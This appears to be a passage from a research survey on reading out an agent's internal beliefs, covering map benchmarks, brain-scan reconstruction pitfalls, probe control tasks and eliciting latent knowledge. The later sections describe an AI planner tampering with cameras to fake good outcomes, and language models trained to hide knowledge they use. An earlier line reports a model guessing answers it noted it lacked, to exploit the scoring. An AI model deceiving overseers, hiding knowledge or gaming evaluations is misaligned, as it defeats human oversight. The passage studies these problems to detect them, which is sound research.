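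Other researchers use this effect deliberately. Wang and colleagues trained agents to write down what they expected to happen, compare it with what did happen, and write an updated belief before acting. This raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on expert examples from 50.7 to 56.7 percent on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The updated belief becomes part of the input for the next step, so it can directly affect what the agent does. *MAP* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must rely on its written map alone to answer questions, including questions about which objects are absent.

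When the task is to produce a map, it matters less when the agent worked it out. In *SpatialScout*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask agents to explore 80 simulated scenes and estimate the positions of 3,140 objects. *SpatialScout-V2* (2026) extends the test to 100 real homes, where seven agents had substantial difficulty locating objects. These tests measure how well an agent can make a map, but not whether it would keep one while doing something else.

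### Errors of format

A model can also represent an object's location correctly but write it down wrongly. In pilot tests, La Malfa and colleagues found that a fixed JSON format led models to list objects endlessly, including 100 chairs in a room with 20. A freer format stopped this. Requesting the map and the next action separately also led models to add many invented objects to the maps. With separate requests, 53 percent of the entries were correct, compared with 74 percent when both were requested together.

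The rules for reading answers can matter even more. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the small model Kimi-VL often left a required field out of its answers. It scored 33.1 percent on questions asked without images because a rule accepted these incomplete answers, and it would have scored 6.5 percent without that rule.

Without the stored map, Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed only 43 percent of the objects it had seen, but 92 percent of its entries were correct. It may have forgotten the other objects, or remembered them but left them out. Asking about each missing object by name would help distinguish these explanations.

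Zhang and colleagues tested their map format by giving both models the true map in that format before asking the spatial questions. The models then scored about 95 percent, so the format can hold the information the questions require, though reading a correct map is easier than writing one.

### Whether the agent uses the map

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write a map before answering the spatial questions, their scores fell slightly. The researchers infer that a model's internal belief is richer than the map it writes. Alternatively, the models may normally answer directly from the observations without forming a complete map, and mistakes in the written map may then mislead them.

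Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the maps are still informative: map quality correlates with scores on the spatial questions. In the vision version, the correlations were 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.645 for Gemini 3 Pro, and in the text version they were 0.418 and 0.466. Squaring these shows that map quality accounts for between 17 and 42 percent of the variation in scores. The correlations could arise even if the models don't use their maps, since an agent that never entered one of the rooms would do badly on both the map and the questions. The researchers treat the maps as a diagnostic aid, not as proof of what causes a failure.

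La Malfa and colleagues tested more directly what an agent's decision depends on. They repeated the final choice of a gathering place after swapping the chosen room's name with another room's, for example "kitchen" with "bedroom". The objects, doors and current image stayed the same. The models with public weights switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 33 percent of runs, compared with 9 percent when they saw the original prompt again. For the commercial models, the figures were 22 and 5 percent. The effect was statistically significant in seven of the eleven models, and only Gemini 4 Argon showed no sign of it.

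Although these agents were given the stored map, changing a room's name often changed their decision. Following the name can be reasonable, because the swap made the prompt contradict itself and a room's name is normally good evidence of what the room contains. When the researchers removed all the names, the agents still made their original choice in 65 to 73 percent of runs, so the recorded objects and doors also influenced them.

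An agent may act against a belief it has correctly reported. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 noted in 37.4 percent of its episodes that it had never seen an object and then answered a question about it anyway. The scoring gave no credit for declining a question that had an answer, so guessing was the better strategy.

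## Reconstructions whose content came from the decoder

A decoder trained on many pictures learns what scenes usually look like, so it can fill in whatever an agent's belief leaves out. The reconstruction may be detailed even though little of it came from the agent. The best-documented case comes from brain imaging, where researchers use scans of a person's brain to reconstruct the pictures that person saw. The scan corresponds to the agent's learned belief.

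### Pictures rebuilt from brain scans

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa and colleagues (2024; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025) examined two methods that had produced strikingly realistic pictures. In both, a linear model called the translator turns a brain scan into features, which are numbers describing the content and rough layout of the picture the person saw. A diffusion model, already trained on a vast collection of images, then draws a picture from those features. One of the methods was Brain-Diffuser, which Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, designed to recover a scene's layout and content together.

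The realistic results came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person. Shirakawa and colleagues found that its pictures fall into only about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and that the training and test sets largely share these groups. Many test pictures also closely resembled a training picture in layout. The generator could therefore produce a convincing picture even if the translator had extracted only "giraffe" from the scan.

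Both methods did poorly on another dataset, Deeprecon, whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training set. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, so having less data could explain part of the drop. But Shirakawa and colleagues ran a test within the first dataset that kept the amount of training data equal. They left one of the 40 groups of pictures, such as skiing, out of training, then checked which group the translator's output for those pictures most resembled. For many groups, the closest match was never the correct one.

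One of the methods also generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. This procedure gave plausible results even with shuffled brain data. If a picture generated without useful signal has a 20 percent chance of looking right, at least one of five will look right 67 percent of the time.

The generator also introduced errors. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave it the correct features instead of features translated from a scan, it produced the right kind of scene but not the picture the person had seen. An older method, iCNN, passed this test, but it comes from the critics' own laboratory, so independent evidence is valuable.

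In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed each brain scan from about 14,000 numbers to 50 before passing it to Brain-Diffuser, a method that reconstructs pictures from scans. The reconstructions kept 89 percent of the original score for matching pixels and 95 percent of the score for matching content. Fifty numbers can still distinguish a huge number of pictures, so this result alone doesn't show that the method makes no use of the scans. But when the researchers replaced the scans with random noise and retrained the method, it still scored high. This belief-blind baseline shows that much of the original score did not depend on the scan.

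### Why the predictions fall back on familiar categories

A linear translator builds every prediction from the features of its training pictures:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where yᵢ contains the features of training picture i and the scan determines the weights mᵢ. Suppose the features consist of three numbers, and every training picture is either a giraffe, (1, 0, 0), or a tennis match, (0, 1, 0). Any weighted sum of these has 0 in the third place. The translator can therefore never output a train, (0, 0, 1), whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". Real pictures vary more than this, so the limit is less strict, but predictions still tend to stay close to the trained groups.

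Simulations generated features in artificial groups, turned them into artificial scans with added noise, and tested a translator on a group it had not seen. With few training groups, it never identified the new one. With enough groups, it identified the new one as well as it did the familiar ones, even though the total amount of training data was the same. The number of groups needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A decoder therefore needs varied training data, but not examples of every possible scene.

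A common way of scoring reconstructions can hide the problem. It asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the true picture than to another picture from the test set. If the test set has k equally large categories, and the decoder recognises the category but nothing else, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q,

where q is its accuracy when the two pictures come from different categories. With ten categories and q = 1, the accuracy is 95 percent, even though the decoder can't tell one giraffe picture from another.

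### How developers have responded

Feng, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations*, cite the critique and feed brain data directly into the diffusion model, without translating it into features first. They also generate several candidates, but choose between them without using the true picture, by predicting the scan each candidate would produce and comparing it with the real scan. A baseline is still needed because the diffusion model has learned what typical scenes look like.

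According to *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI*, a primer on the Natural Scenes Dataset, learned knowledge of images can improve a reconstruction by adding plausible detail that the brain signal does not fully specify. This is reasonable if the aim is to guess the picture well, but the added detail is not evidence about the brain.

Researchers also disagree about scoring. Koide-Majima and colleagues, who reconstruct pictures that people imagine, report in their *FAQ (English)* that their method identified the right picture 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for an older method. They scored each method with the similarity measure it was built on, which they consider fair. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the method by reconstructing pictures using only one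 of its two sets of features. Accuracy was still about 75 percent when they compared pictures by those same features but close to chance when they compared pixels, so the high score mainly showed that the generator had matched its target features.

### A strong generator and a weak belief

A strong generator can mislead researchers when it reconstructs a scene from an agent's belief, just as it can with a brain scan. If the belief records only that the agent is in a kitchen, the generator can still draw a sharp picture with a fridge, a table and a knife on the worktop. Some of these objects will be in roughly the right places because kitchens are alike, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent remembers the knife.

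Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why realism is no longer good evidence of accuracy. Suppose one reconstruction in ten is accurate, and accurate ones always look realistic. If only 1 percent of a weak decoder's inaccurate reconstructions look realistic, a realistic reconstruction is accurate 92 percent of the time. If 90 percent of a strong generator's inaccurate reconstructions look realistic, that figure falls to 11 percent.

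### Random labels as a control

A small probe's answers can also come from its own training rather than from the model it is probing. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives the example of a probe that identifies parts of speech from a language model's internal vectors. The probe might have learned only that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the vectors encode about the sentence.

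To measure how easily a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. They then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

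The same control could work for an agent in a maze of 100 squares. The real task is to say which quarter of the maze contains the ghost. For the control task, the researcher gives every square a random label from 1 to 4, and the probe has to output the label of the square where the agent is standing. Guessing gives 25 percent on the control task. The results might look like this:

| Probe | Ghost's quarter | Random labels | Selectivity |
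|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Large network | 84% | 76% | 8 points |

The large network finds the ghost more often, but it can also memorise an arbitrary answer for most squares. It may have learned where ghosts usually are when the agent stands on a particular square. The linear probe has much less capacity for this, so its 78 percent is better evidence that the belief contains the ghost's position in a simple form. Low selectivity shows only that the large network could have memorised its answers.

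Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective, which favours simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend the best-performing probe, object that the control task is too unlike the real one. In real sentences, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe for that task just memorises each word's label.

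In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48 percent on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The researchers question the assumption that a model's vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels. The vectors usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label.

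*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the correct labels, given the vectors. This total can include the bits needed to describe the probe. In the maze, 100 arbitrary labels with four possible values take 200 bits to write down, whereas a simple rule for reading the ghost's position might take far fewer. A complicated probe therefore scores better than a simple one only if it reduces errors enough to offset its longer description.

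A strong decoder is better for testing whether a belief has lost information about the ghost, while a simple probe is better for testing whether training has made the ghost's position easy to read.

### Checks on a reconstruction

Researchers can test for memorisation more directly with a simulator than with random labels, because a simulator can generate layouts the decoder has never seen. This is one of six checks that together cover most of the ways the content can come from the decoder.

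| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Train a decoder without the belief | The picture shows only what is typical of the environment |
| Decode from an untrained network | Any network with a memory would retain this information |
| Decode from raw observations | The agent's current view already shows the answer |
| Test on held-out layouts | The decoder has memorised familiar layouts |
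| Swap beliefs between episodes | The picture would be just as good with another episode's belief |
| Draw several samples per belief | The generator chose the details at random |

Decoding from raw observations allows two comparisons with decoding from the belief. If a decoder does equally well given only the agent's current view, the reconstruction is no evidence of memory. A decoder given the whole history shows how much of the hidden state can be inferred from the observations. If a decoder that reads the belief does just as well, the belief has kept the information needed for the reconstruction. This doesn't count against the agent, but it also doesn't show whether the agent or the decoder interpreted that information.

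Held-out layouts should differ from the training layouts in whatever the decoder might have memorised. In Guo and colleagues' fixed-object room, testing on new episodes would not have revealed that the object positions were memorised. Holding out whole categories is an even harder test, as the brain-scan results show. A decoder trained only on homes may fail in an office even if the agent's belief about the office is correct, so failing this test does not prove that the agent knows nothing.

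Swapping beliefs tests whether the reconstruction depends on the particular episode. The researcher keeps the decoder unchanged, gives it the belief from another episode, and compares the picture with the original episode's ground truth:

dependence = average score with the right belief − average score with a swapped belief.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose this measure for brain scans in *Seeing Without Seeing*, but have not yet validated it on independent data. They recommend swapping both between and within categories. Suppose a decoder places 70 percent of a kitchen's objects correctly with the right belief, 30 percent with a belief from a different kind of room, and 60 percent with a belief from another kitchen. The dependence is 40 points for the first swap but only 10 for the second, so the belief mostly contributed the fact that the room was a kitchen.

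Swapping in a belief from another episode can lower accuracy more than removing the belief, because the wrong belief can mislead the decoder. If the ghost is in cell 3 in 70 percent of episodes and in cell 4 in the rest, a decoder without a belief can always name cell 3 and be right 70 percent of the time. A decoder that reads a perfect belief is right every time. If it receives a perfect belief from another random episode, it is right only when the ghost is in the same cell in both episodes, which has a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by 42 points, although the belief adds only 30 points to the accuracy the decoder can reach without it.

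If several pictures are sampled from the same belief, details that change between them did not come from the belief. Agreement between pictures is weaker evidence that a detail did come from the belief, because a generator trained on kitchens may put a fridge in every picture. The researcher should decide how many samples to draw, and how to choose between them, before seeing the ground truth. When the decoder contains a large generator, the researcher can also test it by giving it a correct description of the state. If it still draws the wrong room, the generator is causing the error.

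Few brain-imaging studies report all of this. Zhang, Liang and Zhou applied a ten-item checklist to ten studies of imagined pictures. One study reported a control like the belief swap in enough detail to check, and five reported one partially. None reported testing the generator with correct features, although some did not produce pictures and others predate the concern.

### When people cannot supply the right answer

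All these checks assume that the researcher knows the true state, at least in a simulator. A model of the real world may contain information that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to find actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The model may represent the tampering, since it needs to predict the camera images, but the images do not reveal it.

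The problem is to train a reporter, a decoder that answers questions about what the model has captured. Gerlach's announcement of a talk by Christiano gives the example of a video model that computes the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. Earlier experiments trained decoders for such variables on the simulator's records. The reporter's training answers have to come from people, who can give them only for situations they understand.

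Suppose a reporter is trained to answer whether a diamond is still in a vault. It can fit its training answers either by reporting what the model represents as true or by predicting what a person looking at the camera images would conclude.

| What happened | Camera image | Truthful reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in view of the camera | Empty stand | No | No |
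| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case. If the training data contain only cases that people judge correctly, both reporters fit the data perfectly, and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, training gives no reason to prefer the truthful one. If 10 of 1,000 training cases involve a photograph that fooled the people who labelled them, the truthful reporter makes ten apparent errors and the imitator makes none, so training favors the imitator.

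Tests with held-out vault layouts and swapped beliefs can't distinguish a reporter that outputs what the model believes from one that outputs what a person would believe, because both depend on the model's belief and both can work in new vaults. To tell them apart, the researcher needs the true answer in cases where people would be wrong, but that answer is missing in those cases.

As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that need a lot of computation. If the model has already worked out where the diamond is, a truthful reporter only has to look up the answer, while one that imitates a person's answers has to work out what the person would see and infer from it, which might take more computation.

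The counterexample is a model that represents the world in terms very different from ours. It might track individual atoms and have no variable for the diamond. Translating this into an answer about the diamond could take more computation than predicting what a person would say, and the penalty would then favour the imitator. *ARC's first technical report* describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible, and this one doesn't show that the penalty would usually fail.

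Recent experiments study easier versions of the problem, in which researchers know what the model knows because they put it there. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model then acted as an auditor and used various techniques to try to discover the secret.

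The most effective techniques in all three settings were based on prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This shows that a model can reveal information it denies having when asked directly. But these secrets were simple facts that people could recognise and check. In the vault, nobody could tell from a prefilled reply alone whether it still described what a person would conclude.

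*MechELK* (2026) instead searches inside a language model for features that seem to represent knowledge, then tests whether they affect what the model writes. The study reports that this test produced 34 percent fewer false positives than direct probing. The test addresses cases where a model encodes information but does not use it, as with energy in the pendulum network. It might not rule out an imitator, though, because a feature representing what people would conclude can also affect the model's answers.

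*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change what the model learns to report. During training, researchers tell the model how capable its evaluator is, with evaluators ranging from poor to good. Once the model is in use, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They hope it will learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend the pattern to an evaluator that nothing can fool. But no such evaluator appears in training, so the model might instead predict the conclusions of a somewhat more careful person, who would notice a badly placed photograph but miss a perfect one.
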